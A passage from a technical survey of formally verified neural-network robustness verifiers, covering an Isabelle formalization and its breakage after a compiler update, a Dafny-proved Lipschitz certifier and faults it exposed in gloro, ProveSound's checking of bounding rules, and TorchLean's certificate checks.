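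Brucker and Stell guard against this with tests. They import TensorFlow's predictions for some inputs and check in Isabelle that its version of the network gives nearly the same results. For the compass network, the predictions must agree to within 0.001 in the list model and 0.0001 in the graph model. The tests allow a small difference because Isabelle calculates with exact numbers and TensorFlow with rounded ones.

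As a stricter test of the graph version of the compass example, Brucker and Stell also defined the network by hand, neuron by neuron, and a lemma states that the handwritten neurons are identical to the imported ones.

### The breakage in November 2025

That lemma failed in the month the entry was published. On 19 November 2025, Lawrence Paulson, who created Isabelle, sent the Isabelle developers' mailing list a message titled *AFP entry Neural_Networks*, reporting that the entry was "badly broken". Two definitions that should have been identical differed.

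Brucker found the cause about six hours later. Isabelle runs on Poly/ML, a compiler for the ML language, and the coming release of Isabelle used a newer version of it. The two versions gave different results for the same four bytes, C5 10 E8 3B in hexadecimal, which store the bias of the first hidden neuron:

| | Result |
|---|---|
| Isabelle 2025 | 0.007082077209 |
| Isabelle 2025-1 and the development version | 0.007082077 |

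The handwritten network still had the old value. Brucker fixed this by updating the files to match the new output, and in the April 2026 version of the handwritten network the bias is 7082077/1000000000.

The next day, Paulson was surprised that the meaning of a fixed bit pattern could change from year to year, and asked how anyone could know it wouldn't change again. Peter Lammich suggested that only the printing had changed, since both decimals round to the same 32-bit number. Brucker agreed. Makarius, one of Isabelle's developers, traced the change to the update from Poly/ML 5.9.1 to 5.9.2 and asked whether the new behavior was more or less correct.

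The arithmetic supports Lammich. The four bytes stand for exactly 15208645/2147483648, or about 0.00708207720891. Neighboring 32-bit numbers in this range are about 4.7 × 10⁻¹⁰ apart. The new decimal is 2.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ from the exact value, less than half that gap, so it still identifies the right number. The old decimal was about 2,000 times closer. Either is a reasonable way to print a 32-bit number, but the import code turned the printed decimal into an exact fraction, and the two decimals give different fractions.

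The failed lemma equated two particular networks that were no longer equal, so its proof was bound to fail. The general soundness theorems were not at fault, since they hold for all weights, including those in both versions of this network.

The change was also harmless in practice. The largest weight leading out of the affected neuron is about −2.4, so the difference in the bias changes the network's outputs by at most 5 × 10⁻¹⁰. The comparison with TensorFlow's predictions would not have caught this, because it allows errors 200,000 times larger. Brucker said the strict test had worked as intended, giving early warning of changes that would otherwise go unnoticed.

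A formalization needs upkeep even when its authors change nothing. Brucker and Stell hadn't changed the network or the algorithm, but an update to the compiler underneath Isabelle stopped their files from building. To fix this, they only had to replace numbers in a definition and could leave the general proofs as they were. A certifying verifier can also have this kind of problem, because a proved checker needs code to read its input files.

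Paulson wondered whether anyone had ever formalized an algorithm for converting floating-point numbers to decimals. The repair doesn't answer his question, because the import still depends on Poly/ML's conversion. Code that computed the fraction 15208645/2147483648 directly from the bits would avoid that dependence.

The strict test also catches mismatches only in the network it compares. The list version of the compass example has a handwritten network too, but its first bias is about 0.0915, not 0.0071, and its other numbers differ as well. No lemma compares that network with the imported one, so the mismatch causes no error.

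## A robustness certifier proved correct in Dafny

*A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (Tobler, Syeda and Murray, 2025) presents a verified verifier that runs as an ordinary program and works on image classifiers with more than 1,000 hidden neurons. Brucker and Stell's published examples, by contrast, run inside Isabelle on networks with at most about two dozen neurons. Tobler, Syeda and Murray wrote their certifier in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. The programmer states what each piece of code must achieve, and Dafny tries to prove automatically that the code does so.

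Tobler and colleagues call their program a certifier because it certifies a network's outputs as robust. It doesn't produce a certificate for another program to check. They chose a simple algorithm because proving an implementation correct takes roughly ten times as much effort as writing it.

### Two stages

The certifier handles only local robustness, and its ε limits the Euclidean distance between two inputs rather than the change in each pixel. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, an ε of 0.3 allows one pixel to change by 0.3, or all 784 pixels of a 28×28 image to change by about 0.01 each.

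The test compares the network's margins with its Lipschitz constants. The margin between two classes is the difference between their scores. Let Lᵢⱼ be a Lipschitz constant for the margin between classes i and j, so that moving the input by ε changes this margin by at most εLᵢⱼ. If class j has the highest score, no input within ε can change the answer as long as

yⱼ − yᵢ > εLᵢⱼ for every other class i.

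The certifier computes the constants once per network and then makes these comparisons for each output. An output that fails the test gets the equivalent of "unknown".

As in Brucker and Stell's Isabelle proofs, each constant is a product with one term per layer. A hidden layer contributes the norm of its weight matrix W, written ‖W‖, which is the largest factor by which W can lengthen a vector. In the last layer, only the difference between the two classes' rows of weights matters. With n layers, this gives

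Lᵢⱼ = ‖rowⱼ − rowᵢ‖ × ‖Wₙ₋₁‖ × … × ‖W₁‖.

For example, a network with two inputs and two classes might have scores y₁ = ReLU(3x₁) and y₂ = ReLU(4x₂). The hidden layer has norm 4. The last layer copies the hidden neurons, so its rows are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and their difference has length √2. The constant L is 4√2, or about 5.66. The input (2, 0.5) gets scores of 6 and 2, a margin of 4. The output passes for ε = 0.5, where εL is about 2.83, but fails for ε = 0.75, where εL is about 4.24 and exceeds the margin.

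That second output is in fact robust, because the nearest input with tied scores is 0.8 away. The smallest valid constant is 5. The product is larger because it combines two worst cases that can't happen together. The hidden layer amplifies changes most when only x₂ changes, while the last layer amplifies them most when the two hidden neurons move in opposite directions.

### What Dafny proves

The comparison stage takes an output y, a distance ε and a table of constants. If it returns true, then for any network N for which the constants are valid and any input x with N(x) = y, N is guaranteed to assign the same class throughout the ball of radius ε around x. Another guarantee is that the constants from the first stage are valid.

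The code computes each constant in a loop that starts at the last layer and multiplies by the norm of each earlier layer in turn. To prove facts about a loop, Dafny needs an invariant, a statement that stays true on every pass. Here the invariant is that the current product is a valid constant for the layers included so far. In the example, √2 is valid for the last layer alone and 4√2 for the whole network. Tobler and colleagues proved two lemmas to show that the invariant holds at the start, and a third to show that multiplying by the next norm preserves it.

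The proof also covers optimized code. The step that requires the most computation multiplies a matrix by its own transpose. The specification defines this product with simple recursive functions, while the program uses arrays and computes only half the entries, because the result is symmetric. Dafny checks that the fast version matches the specification.

### Bounding a norm from above

A program can't compute a matrix norm exactly, so the certifier needs an upper bound. Brucker and Stell, working in Isabelle, use the simplest one, the Frobenius norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Such simple formulas are too loose for deep networks. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, found that they overestimate the norm of each hidden layer by a factor of 4 to 16. Over a whole network the error reaches a factor of 10⁴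 to 10¹⁰, and no output would be certified.

Tobler and colleagues use Gram iteration, a method from *Efficient Bound of Lipschitz Constant for Convolutional Layers by Gram Iteration* (2023). Each step replaces the matrix M with MᵀM, which squares its norm. After n steps, the program computes the Frobenius norm and takes its square root n times, which gives an upper bound on the original norm. The bound tightens with each step because squaring increases the largest stretch relative to the others. The hidden layer in the example has a true norm of 4, and its bound starts at 5 and falls to 4.28, 4.05 and 4.002 over three steps.

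Without rescaling, the entries would soon become enormous. The program therefore divides each result by a bound on its Frobenius norm and cuts every entry to 16 decimal places. Cutting could lower the norm and make the bound unsound, so the program also bounds the norm of the part it discarded, E, and adds it back:

‖M‖ ≤ ‖Truncate(M)‖ + ‖E‖.

Square roots need similar care, so the program uses Heron's method, which repeatedly replaces a guess r for √x with (r + x/r)/2. A guess that starts above the true root never falls below it. All these calculations use exact fractions, which is how Dafny compiles real numbers.

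### What the proof assumes

The Dafny proof assumes three mathematical facts without proving them: the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, that the spectral norm of MᵀM is the square of the spectral norm of M, and that a matrix's Frobenius norm is never smaller than its spectral norm. All three are textbook results, so the main risk is that the code misstates them. The developers also specify square roots and matrix norms by their properties without constructing them.

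Trusting Dafny itself is a bigger assumption. *Verified VCG and Verified Compiler for Dafny* (Nezamabadi, 2025) reports that nobody has proved Dafny's verifier or compiler correct, and that both have had soundness bugs. Compilation also involves a second toolchain, because Dafny first translates a program into a language such as C# or Rust (Nezamabadi, 2025, *Baking for Dafny*). Like most of the others, the theorem also assumes that the network computes with real numbers.

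### The faults in the original certifier

Leino, Wang and Fredrikson devised this way of certifying outputs in *Globally-Robust Neural Networks* (2021) and implemented it in a library, *gloro*. Tobler and colleagues found one soundness problem in the design and three in the implementation.

Leino and colleagues estimate norms with the power method, which repeatedly multiplies a random vector by MᵀM and then measures how much M stretches the result. The design problem is that this estimate approaches the norm from below, as *How Many Power Iteration Steps do 1-Lipschitz Networks Need?* (2025) also points out, but a robustness guarantee needs an upper bound. In the two-class example, a starting vector of (1, 0) would never change direction, and the method would return 3 instead of 4. The constant would then be about 4.24, and the output would pass at ε = 0.9 although a tie lies only 0.8 away.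 A random vector is very unlikely to point in exactly that direction, but stopping too early also gives an underestimate. Leino and colleagues accepted underestimates during training but required the method to converge before certification.

One of the implementation faults affects layers with small weights. To keep the vector manageable, gloro divides it by its length, after adding 10⁻⁹ to the length to avoid dividing by zero. When the length is smaller than 10⁻⁹, the vector shrinks at each step, and so does the estimate. An attacker can exploit this by repeatedly halving the weights in one layer and doubling those in the next, which leaves the true Lipschitz constants essentially unchanged. Tobler and colleagues did this to an ordinary digit classifier. At ε = 1.58, gloro reported that 98.42% of the test images were both correctly classified and robust, but they found adversarial examples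 for 8,682 of the images it had certified.

The code also mishandles ties. It should leave only the winning class out of the comparison, but it leaves out every class whose score equals the winner's. If all the scores are equal, nothing remains to compare, and gloro certifies the output for any ε. Such an input lies on the boundary between classes, so it isn't robust. Someone who knows the weights can search for such inputs by gradient descent, and Tobler and colleagues found them for all three of the classifiers they later used in their evaluation.

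The last fault comes from floating-point rounding. For a toy network with weights of about 10⁻³⁸, gloro computed Lipschitz constants of 0 and certified every output at every distance. The Dafny certifier gave a bound of 7.3 × 10⁻¹² for the same network. This is safe but more than 10²⁶ times too large, because the square-root routine stops once its guess changes by 10⁻¹¹ or less.

### Would a checker have caught them?

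Ordinary testing would probably have missed these faults, because gloro's share of certified images was within 0.3 percentage points of the proved figure on all three classifiers in the evaluation. A proof must cover tied scores and tiny weights even if they never come up in testing, so gloro's code could not have met the Dafny specification as written. Tobler and colleagues report finding the problems during the project but don't trace each one to a failed proof.

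A proved checker would have blocked the false answers too. The certificate could be a list of claimed norms, and the checker would confirm that each is an upper bound and then repeat the comparison of scores. To confirm that c is at least ‖M‖, it can check that c²I − MᵀM has no negative eigenvalues, where I is the identity matrix. For the false claim c = 3 in the example, this matrix has 9 − 9 = 0 and 9 − 16 = −7 on its diagonal, so the checker would reject the claim. It would also reject tied scores, since a margin of 0 can't exceed εL.

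How soon the rejections would alert developers depends on the fault. Norms from the power method would often be rejected, because even a good estimate is usually slightly below the true norm, so developers would soon notice the design problem. The tie error would cause a rejection only when someone submitted a tied output, and would remain unnoticed and harmless until then.

An unproved checker would offer less protection here than it does for Marabou. Much of the checker's work would be comparing scores, which is where gloro's tie error occurred, so the checker's developers could easily repeat the mistake. The method also involves no search that a certificate would let the checker skip, so the checker would be nearly as complicated as the certifier. Proving the certifier itself correct is therefore the natural choice.

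### Accuracy and running time

Tobler and colleagues tested the certifier on a laptop with three classifiers that they had trained for it:

| | MNIST | Fashion MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images | handwritten digits | clothing | small color photos |
| Hidden layers | 8 | 12 | 8 |
| Hidden neurons | 1,024 | 1,664 | 1,536 |
| Distance ε | 0.3 | 0.25 | 0.141 |
| Accuracy | 98.4% | 89.1% | 57.7% |
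| Certified robust | 95.74% | 83.65% | 46.12% |
| Certified and correct | 95.40% | 79.54% | 35.95% |
| Time to compute the constants | 17 minutes | 20 minutes | 19 hours |

After that, each output takes about 8 milliseconds, including reading the input file and printing the result. The wait for CIFAR-10 comes mainly from its large input layer, which has 3,072 columns, and from exact arithmetic. Users wait once per network, and again whenever they retrain it.

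Murray later cut the CIFAR-10 computation to 19.5 seconds by running Gram iteration in double precision and adding a bound on the rounding error. The speedup required a new proof, which Murray developed in the proof assistant Rocq with AI tools. The fast program itself is unverified Python, but Murray tested its core against the Dafny certifier's outputs on the same three classifiers.

### Training the network to suit the certifier

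These results depend on a training method that keeps the Lipschitz constants small. Leino and colleagues add an extra "not certified" class to the network. Its score is the highest value that any rival class could reach under the worst-case change in margin. Training always treats this class as a wrong answer, so the network does well only when the correct class outscores the others by enough to pass the test. Tobler and colleagues remove the extra class after training.

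In Leino and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments with convolutional networks, an ordinarily trained network had an accuracy of 85.7% and a Lipschitz bound of about 12 million, and none of its outputs were certified. Robust training reduced the bound to about 16, and 58.4% of the test images were both correctly classified and certified, but accuracy fell to 77.0%. The certifier is therefore of little use for a network that someone else has trained in the usual way.

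Training can matter more than the precision of the verifier. Murray ran DeepPoly, a verifier based on linear relaxation, on Tobler and colleagues' classifiers, using a smaller region around each image than the Lipschitz test used. On Fashion MNIST, DeepPoly certified 49.4% of the images as robust and correctly classified, compared with 79.5% for the Lipschitz test. On CIFAR-10, DeepPoly certified 41.3% and the Lipschitz test 36.0%.

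The Dafny certifier accepts only fully connected ReLU networks without biases. Biases don't affect Lipschitz constants, and Tobler and colleagues expect them to be easy to add. Convolutional layers would need more work. The restriction hurts performance. Tobler and colleagues cite an unverified result of 78.1% on CIFAR-10 at the same ε, more than twice their own. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) has since scaled Lipschitz-based certification to networks with one to two billion parameters, also without a verified implementation.

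### What incompleteness costs

The certifier certifies 46.1% of the CIFAR-10 images as robust, and Murray's attacks showed that at least 33.4% are not, which leaves 20.5% undecided. On MNIST, the share of images that survived Tobler and colleagues' attacks was only 1.7 percentage points higher than the share certified.

More computing time doesn't help this certifier settle an undecided case, whereas a branch-and-bound verifier could keep splitting it. Extra Gram steps bring each layer's bound closer to its true norm, but the product of the true norms can still be too large. In the two-class example, it stays at 5.66 instead of 5. The certifier doesn't look for counterexamples, so a user whose output fails the test has to run an attack or another verifier to find out whether one exists.

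## ConstraintFlow and ProveSound, which prove the bounding rules but not the whole tool

Tobler and colleagues proved a whole program correct, but it uses only one bounding method. ConstraintFlow and ProveSound handle many methods but prove less about each. *ConstraintFlow* (Singh, Sarita and colleagues, 2024) introduced a small language of the same name for writing the rules a verifier uses to bound each layer. ProveSound automatically checks that such rules are sound. *Automated Verification of Soundness of DNN Certifiers* (Singh, Sarita and colleagues, 2025) describes the full procedure.

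### Writing the ReLU rule

DeepPoly, a linear relaxation method, stores four bounds for each neuron: two numbers l and u, and two linear expressions L and U in other neurons. The first line of its ConstraintFlow specification declares these bounds and the condition that l ≤ n ≤ u and L ≤ n ≤ U, where n is the neuron's value. ProveSound later uses this condition as the property to prove.

Each operation then gets a rule. For h = ReLU(z), where z lies between l and u, the rule has three cases:

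| Case | New l | New u | New L | New U |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| l ≥ 0 | l | u | z | z |
| u ≤ 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| l < 0 < u | 0 | u | 0 | u(z − l)/(u − l) |

In ConstraintFlow this is a single if-then-else expression. The main listings in both papers test l > 0 and u < 0 instead, so a neuron with l = u = 0 falls into the last case, where the rule divides zero by zero. The code Singh and colleagues give for their 2025 evaluation avoids this division.

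### What ProveSound has to prove

A rule is sound if true bounds on the neurons it reads always lead to true bounds on its output. For the last row of the table, this means:

if l < 0 < u, l ≤ z ≤ u and h = max(0, z), then 0 ≤ h ≤ u and h ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

Once every rule passes, soundness for a whole network follows by induction over the layers, as it did in Isabelle.

ProveSound passes the statement to Z3, an SMT solver, which is a program that decides whether a logical formula containing arithmetic has a solution. Z3 searches for numbers that satisfy the "if" part and break the "then" part. If none exist, the rule is sound, and any that Z3 finds are a counterexample. For example, if a developer had mistyped the bound as u(z + l)/(u − l), Z3 could return l = −1, u = 1 and z = 1, where the neuron outputs 1 but the faulty bound is 0.

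The correct rule needs the same two-case argument that a developer would write out in a proof assistant. Here Z3 finds it without help.

### One symbolic network for all networks

The rule has to work for any ReLU in a network of any shape. ProveSound therefore builds a small network, which Singh and colleagues call a symbolic DNN, and represents every value and bound in it as an unknown. It starts with only the output neuron and the neurons that feed it, which for ReLU means two neurons in total. The rule depends only on these neurons, so the rest of the network can't affect the result, and any ReLU in a real network corresponds to one assignment of values to the unknowns.

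Some rules look further back. In one variant of the ReLU rule, the new U refers to the neurons behind z instead of to z itself. ProveSound detects that it needs the contents of z's upper expression, writes that expression as c₀ + c₁n₁ + c₂n₂, and adds n₁ and n₂ to the symbolic network with unknown bounds of their own. It assumes those bounds are true but makes no assumption about where the two neurons sit. (The example uses two neurons to keep it readable. The real limit is much higher.)

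Affine layers are harder because DeepPoly's rule contains a loop. To find a lower bound for n = 2h₁ − h₂, DeepPoly replaces h₁ with its lower expression and h₂, which has a negative coefficient, with its upper one. It repeats this until only the network's inputs remain, so the number of rounds depends on the network's depth. ProveSound can't unroll a loop of unknown length, so the user has to supply an invariant, here that the current expression never exceeds n. Z3 checks that the invariant holds at the start and that each replacement preserves it.

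The invariant holds after every round, so the loop can safely stop after any of them. Singh and colleagues use this to verify a variant of DeepPoly that stops two layers back. Developers often make such changes for speed, and the original pen-and-paper proofs don't cover them.

A rule can also call an outside optimizer, for example to minimize an expression. ProveSound doesn't check the optimizer and assumes its answer is a valid bound.

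Singh and colleagues prove on paper that if a rule passes on the symbolic network, it is sound on every real network within certain size limits. They also prove that if a rule has no loops or optimizer calls and is sound within those limits, the procedure can prove it sound, although Z3's worst-case running time is doubly exponential.

### Size limits, and what changed in 2025

ProveSound limits the number of inputs per neuron because Z3 needs a formula of fixed length, so ProveSound has to write out every term of an affine layer. The 2024 version allowed up to 2,048 inputs per affine neuron and 10 per pooling neuron. It set no limit on the number of layers, and operations with one or two inputs, such as ReLU, needed no size limit.

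The 2025 evaluation kept the same limits for its main results, though it also timed affine rules with up to 8,192 inputs. The first layer of Tobler and colleagues' CIFAR-10 classifier has 3,072 inputs, so covering it would require a run with a higher limit. A proof for 2,048 inputs doesn't cover 2,049, although there is no reason to expect the affine rule to fail there. LeanCert's layer theorem, by contrast, holds for any width.

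The main change in 2025 was a formal definition of the language. The 2024 version had none, so nobody could prove that the checking procedure was right. Singh and colleagues added a grammar, a type system and a precise account of what each construct computes, and then the proofs about the symbolic network. They also covered more operations, including multiplication, average pooling and HardSwish. Users can write rules for sigmoid and tanh, but the procedure still could not check them, because the resulting questions involve exponentials and may be undecidable.

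### Proof times and seeded faults

The 2025 evaluation covers the rules of several existing methods. DeepZ, RefineZono and Hybrid Zonotope describe neurons with shared noise variables, which record how neurons move together, and Vegas adds a backward pass through the network. The table gives Z3's proof times in seconds on a laptop processor:

| Method | ReLU | Affine, 2,048 inputs | Max pooling, 10 inputs |
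|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 0.5 | 541 | 4 |
| DeepPoly and CROWN | 1.5 | 890 | 197 |
| DeepZ | 0.5 | 855 | 365 |
| RefineZono | 1.0 | 330 | 376 |
| Hybrid Zonotope | 1.0 | not tested | 11 |
| Vegas, backward rules | 0.6 | 25 | no rule exists |

The slowest proof, for DeepPoly's affine rule, took about 15 minutes, half as long as in 2024. Users run each rule's proof only once and don't have to repeat it for every network.

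ConstraintFlow specifications are short. Singh and colleagues wrote DeepPoly's ReLU and affine rules in 13 lines, and the rules for every method in the 2024 evaluation took fewer than 45. They compare this with thousands of lines in existing libraries. The comparison favors ConstraintFlow, because those libraries run on real networks and ConstraintFlow could not at that point.

To test whether ProveSound catches unsound rules, Singh and colleagues planted random faults in the rules. They swapped one operation for another (+ for −, or max for min), one bound for another, one function for another, or the input neuron for the output neuron. ProveSound detected the faults, usually within a second for simple operations. Pooling took longer, and Z3 ran for 1,396 seconds before finding the fault in DeepPoly's max-pooling rule, seven times as long as it took to prove the correct rule.

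These results show that ProveSound catches typing slips, but not how many rules in released tools are wrong. Neither evaluation reports a fault in a released tool, but Tobler and colleagues' project found four real problems in gloro.

One of the rules that ProveSound can't check contains a mistake. The appendix to the 2025 paper gives a DeepPoly rule for the sigmoid function σ, and the rule's lower bound uses the smaller of the slopes at l and u. The code computes the slope as 1 − σ(x), but the correct formula is σ(x)(1 − σ(x)). With l = −1 and u = 1, the lower bound at x = 1 is about 0.81, which is greater than σ(1), about 0.73.

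### From a sound rule to running code

A proof about a ConstraintFlow rule doesn't apply to auto_LiRPA or ERAN, two widely used libraries that implement such rules. Singh and colleagues considered verifying the libraries directly with a tool such as Dafny, but judged this unsuitable because the code is large and mixes the mathematics with low-level programming. A library could therefore contain the incorrect formula u(z + l)/(u − l) even though ProveSound had approved the correct one.

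*Automatic Tensor-level Execution of Abstract Interpreters for Neural Networks* (Singh, Sarita and colleagues, 2025) narrows this gap with Neuton, a compiler that turns ConstraintFlow rules into Python code. A rule describes one neuron, but fast code has to process whole layers as arrays, and the translation is easy to get wrong. For example, multiplying the vector (10, 1) entry by entry with the matrix whose rows are (1, 2) and (3, 4) gives rows (10, 2) and (30, 4) if the vector lines up with the columns, or (10, 20) and (3, 4) if it lines up with the rows. Both versions run without an error, but the wrong one can produce unsound bounds.

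Neuton works out the alignment from the rule. Singh and colleagues prove on paper that the compiled code computes the same bounds as the rule for every neuron, provided the underlying library's array operations are correct. They compiled eight methods, each 11 to 67 lines long, and ran them on 32 networks. The compiled DeepPoly ran at 0.73 times the speed of auto_LiRPA's version, and the compiled IBP ran three times as fast as auto_LiRPA's, so speed is not a strong reason to write the bounding code by hand.

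ProveSound's proofs are about real numbers, so rounding can still make a bound wrong. Suppose a computer kept only three decimal places. For l = −1 and u = 0.5, the upper line for ReLU is z/3 + 1/3, which the computer would store as 0.333z + 0.333. At z = 0.5 this gives 0.4995, just below the neuron's true output of 0.5. Floating-point arithmetic makes the same kind of error, but much smaller.

The proof also doesn't cover the branch-and-bound loop. ConstraintFlow describes how bounds pass through a network, not how a verifier splits a query, so ProveSound can't detect a skipped case, although the certificate checkers can. ConstraintFlow also lacks rules that bound several neurons jointly, which Singh and colleagues leave to future work.

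### The work of adding a rule

ProveSound makes the rules it can handle much easier to maintain. Singh and colleagues wrote rules for five activation functions and operations, including ReLU6 and HardSwish, in each of eight methods. Z3 proved each of the 40 rules in 0.2 to 5.3 seconds. In a proof assistant, a developer would have to write a proof for each rule, or at least guide the software through its cases, and might have to repair the proof after every change. With ProveSound, the developer reruns the check, but must still supply an invariant by hand when a rule contains a new kind of loop.

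A developer still has to invent the rule, and language models can help. In *Cost-Driven Synthesis of Sound Abstract Interpreters*, Gu, Singh and Singh (2025) had models propose ConstraintFlow rules and gave them ProveSound's counterexamples as feedback. One task was HardSigmoid, which is 0 below −3, 1 above 3 and a straight line in between. An early attempt by Llama 4 Maverick used the same line as both the lower and the upper bound. For inputs from −4 to 4, that line is x/8 + 1/2. At x = 3 it gives 0.875, which is too low to be an upper bound because the true output is 1. Llama needed several rounds of feedback to find a sound rule, while GPT-5 found one without any counterexamples.

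A rule can pass the check without being useful. When l is below −3 and u is at least 0, the DeepPoly rule for HardSwish uses an upper line that is sound but very loose. With l = −4 and u = 3, the line reaches 21 at x = 3, where the true output is 3. PolyZ, a new method that Singh and colleagues had described as more precise than DeepPoly, was exactly as precise and slower on all 32 networks when they later compiled it with Neuton.

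Z3 could not verify the rules that Gu and colleagues generated for GELU, ELU and sigmoid, which involve exponentials or similar functions, so they had to verify these by hand. They describe the GELU rule as taking its numeric bounds from the two ends of the input interval, on the grounds that GELU is monotonic. But GELU is not monotonic, and falls to about −0.17 near x = −0.75 before rising. For inputs from −3 to 1, the rule would therefore give an unsound lower bound of about −0.004.

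A proof assistant would have exposed this mistake, because the developer would have had to prove that GELU is monotonic, which is false. Proof assistants can also handle exponentials, though the proofs are longer. Writing them may be getting easier, since Murray used AI tools to develop the Rocq proof for the faster Lipschitz certifier. AI tools like those that propose rules for ProveSound can also write proofs in Rocq or Lean, which reduces ProveSound's advantage even on the simple rules.

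## TorchLean, which uses both routes

ProveSound checks bounding rules, which other programs then have to implement. TorchLean puts the network, the rules and the program that applies them in Lean 4, a proof assistant where developers can write ordinary programs and prove theorems about them. The May 2026 revision of *TorchLean*, by Robert Joseph George and colleagues, describes two ways to verify a network. Lean can compute the bounds itself, or it can check bounds from an outside solver such as α,β-CROWN. Huan Zhang, a co-author, also led the 2018 paper that introduced CROWN, the linear relaxation method behind α,β-CROWN.

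### One definition of the network

A TorchLean user writes a network much as in PyTorch, by stacking layers. TorchLean then translates it into a graph. Each node has a number, a label for its operation (such as "linear" or "relu"), the shape of its output, and the numbers of the nodes that feed it, called its parents. Parents have lower numbers than their children, so a program can process the nodes in numerical order. The weights are in a separate table, indexed by node number.

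Lean uses this graph to run the network, compute gradients and compute bounds. For a restricted class of programs, George and colleagues prove that evaluating the translated graph gives the same output, or the same error, as evaluating the original program. The proof doesn't yet cover other TorchLean programs, or networks written outside Lean. The Imandra theorem about Marabou's certificates doesn't cover translation at all, because it starts from a query that another program has already translated.

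Networks trained elsewhere have to be imported. For competition benchmarks, a Python script reads the network and property and writes a file that Lean turns into a graph. No theorem covers the script. A newer Python package captures a PyTorch or JAX model the first time it runs, then checks the graph's structure and types. According to TorchLean's overview page, *Formalizing Neural Networks in Lean*, these checks "don't prove that it matches the Python program".

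### Bounds computed in Lean

TorchLean's IBP program visits the nodes in order and computes a box for each one, with a lower and an upper bound for every number the node outputs. Its soundness theorem has this form:

for every node i: if the network's value at i is vᵢ and the computed box is Bᵢ, then vᵢ lies in Bᵢ.

The theorem assumes that the input lies in the input box and that the graph uses only supported operations. It follows from a more general theorem that applies to any list of boxes, whoever produced it. If each box agrees with the rule for its node, given the boxes of the node's parents, then every box contains the true value. George and colleagues then show that Lean's own program produces such a list, so native propagation is certificate checking in which that program produces the certificate.

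The *Verification* chapter of TorchLean's guide lists the supported operations, which include addition, subtraction, multiplication, linear layers, ReLU, sigmoid, tanh, sine and cosine. ProveSound can't check rules for sigmoid or tanh, but a developer using Lean can supply a proof that an automatic solver fails to find. Convolution isn't on the list, so the theorem doesn't cover most image classifiers. Some of the other bounds, especially for transcendental functions, are heuristics that the code marks as not sound. Users therefore have to check their network's operations against the list before treating a result as proved.

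TorchLean also computes linear bounds. It can work forward and bound each node by linear functions of the input, or work backward from one quantity, such as the margin between two scores. The guide gives an example with scores x and x − 0.1, where x lies between 0 and 1. The first score is always 0.1 higher, but bounding each score separately shows only that the margin is at least −0.9. Working backward from the difference cancels x and gives exactly 0.1.

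If an operation has no linear rule yet, TorchLean uses its IBP bounds as constant linear bounds, which are sound but looser. This makes new operations easier to add, because developers can start with an interval rule and write a linear one later.

### Checking one node

A certificate from an outside solver lists a box and two linear bounds for each node. For a ReLU it can also give the slope α of the lower line and a phase, which marks the neuron as on, off or undecided. Lean checks the nodes in order.

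Consider a node that computes y = 3x₁ − 2x₂ + 0.5, where x₁ lies between 0 and 1 and x₂ between −1 and 2. The check of its box has four steps:

1. Lean confirms that the node exists, that its shape fits the graph, and that it has already checked the node's parents.
2. It reads the weights from its own table, not from the certificate.
3. It computes the box from the parents' boxes. The lowest value is 3·0 − 2·2 + 0.5 = −3.5, and the highest is 3·1 − 2·(−1) + 0.5 = 5.5.
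4. It compares this box with the one in the certificate.

| Box in the certificate | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| [−3.5, 5.5] | accept | same as the computed box |
| [−4, 6] | accept | contains the computed box |
| [−3, 5.5] | reject | x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 2 give −3.5 |

The looser box [−4, 6] is acceptable because it contains every value that y can take. It may widen the boxes of later nodes and so make the final property impossible to prove, but it can't make a false property look true. A tighter box could leave out a value that y can take, which could give a wrong bound for a later node computed from it.

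Lean also rejects a correct, tighter box if it can't derive that box from the parents. In the network that computes |x|, an output box of [0, 1] would be correct, but the hidden neurons' boxes imply only [0, 2]. The linear bounds do imply the upper limit of 1, and Lean can repeat that calculation.

A ReLU needs an extra check on its phase. If the input z lies in [−1, 2], Lean rejects both "on" and "off", because z can be negative or positive. If the phase is "undecided", Lean uses the upper line 2(z + 1)/3 and the lower line αz, where α must be between 0 and 1. If z lies in [0.3, 2], the certificate can mark the ReLU "on", and Lean then uses h = z exactly. A Lean theorem shows that these rules are sound for every permitted α, however the solver chose it.

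The paper describes the one-sided comparison in the table, but the guide describes a different test for certificate files. Lean accepts a file only if its bounds match the recomputed ones within a tolerance, to allow for rounding when the solver writes numbers as decimals. A looser bound can therefore fail this test. Rejecting it is safe, and may be hard to avoid for linear bounds, which are harder to compare than boxes. For example, on [−1, 2], 0 and z are both valid lower lines for a ReLU, and neither is looser everywhere.

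The tolerance also lets through bounds that are slightly too tight, but the theorem about lists of boxes assumes that each box agrees with its rule. Small errors could add up if Lean computes each node from the certificate's bounds for its parents. For example, if the tolerance is 0.001 and each of ten layers doubles its input, errors as large as the tolerance at every layer would add up to about 1 at the output. Ordinary rounding errors are unlikely to line up like this, but someone could forge a certificate with errors that do.

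### Certificates for split queries

A certificate for a branch-and-bound run also has to show that its cases cover the whole input region. George and colleagues describe a checker that confirms this coverage, as well as the bounds and the property in each case.

The file format that TorchLean accepts from α,β-CROWN supports a much weaker check. According to TorchLean's *Verification Certificates*, Lean confirms that each case's box lies inside the root box, that the lists have the right lengths, and that every case marked "verified" has a lower bound above its threshold. Lean doesn't recompute the lower bounds, so if the threshold were 0 and a bug made the solver write 1 instead of the correct bound of −1, the case would still pass.

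The listed checks don't include coverage either. The exporter builds the root box from the smallest and largest coordinates in the cases. If a solver exported only the cases [−1, −0.5] and [0.5, 1], the root box would be [−1, 1] and both cases would lie inside it, although neither covers the points between −0.5 and 0.5. The Imandra checker would reject a split with this gap. TorchLean's *Two-Stage Verification Workflows* confirms that these files "do not yet carry a fully checkable proof" of the bounds.

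Lean checks more in the node-by-node format but makes only limited use of splits. α,β-CROWN gives each split on a neuron a multiplier β, whereas β in a TorchLean certificate is only the neuron's phase, and Lean accepts "on" only if the neuron's box already excludes negative z. A split therefore helps only when it narrows the box, as splitting the input can. For example, if z = x − 0.5 and x lies between 0 and 1, the neuron is undecided, but splitting the input at x = 0.5 leaves it off in the lower half and on in the upper half.

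### Where the proofs stop

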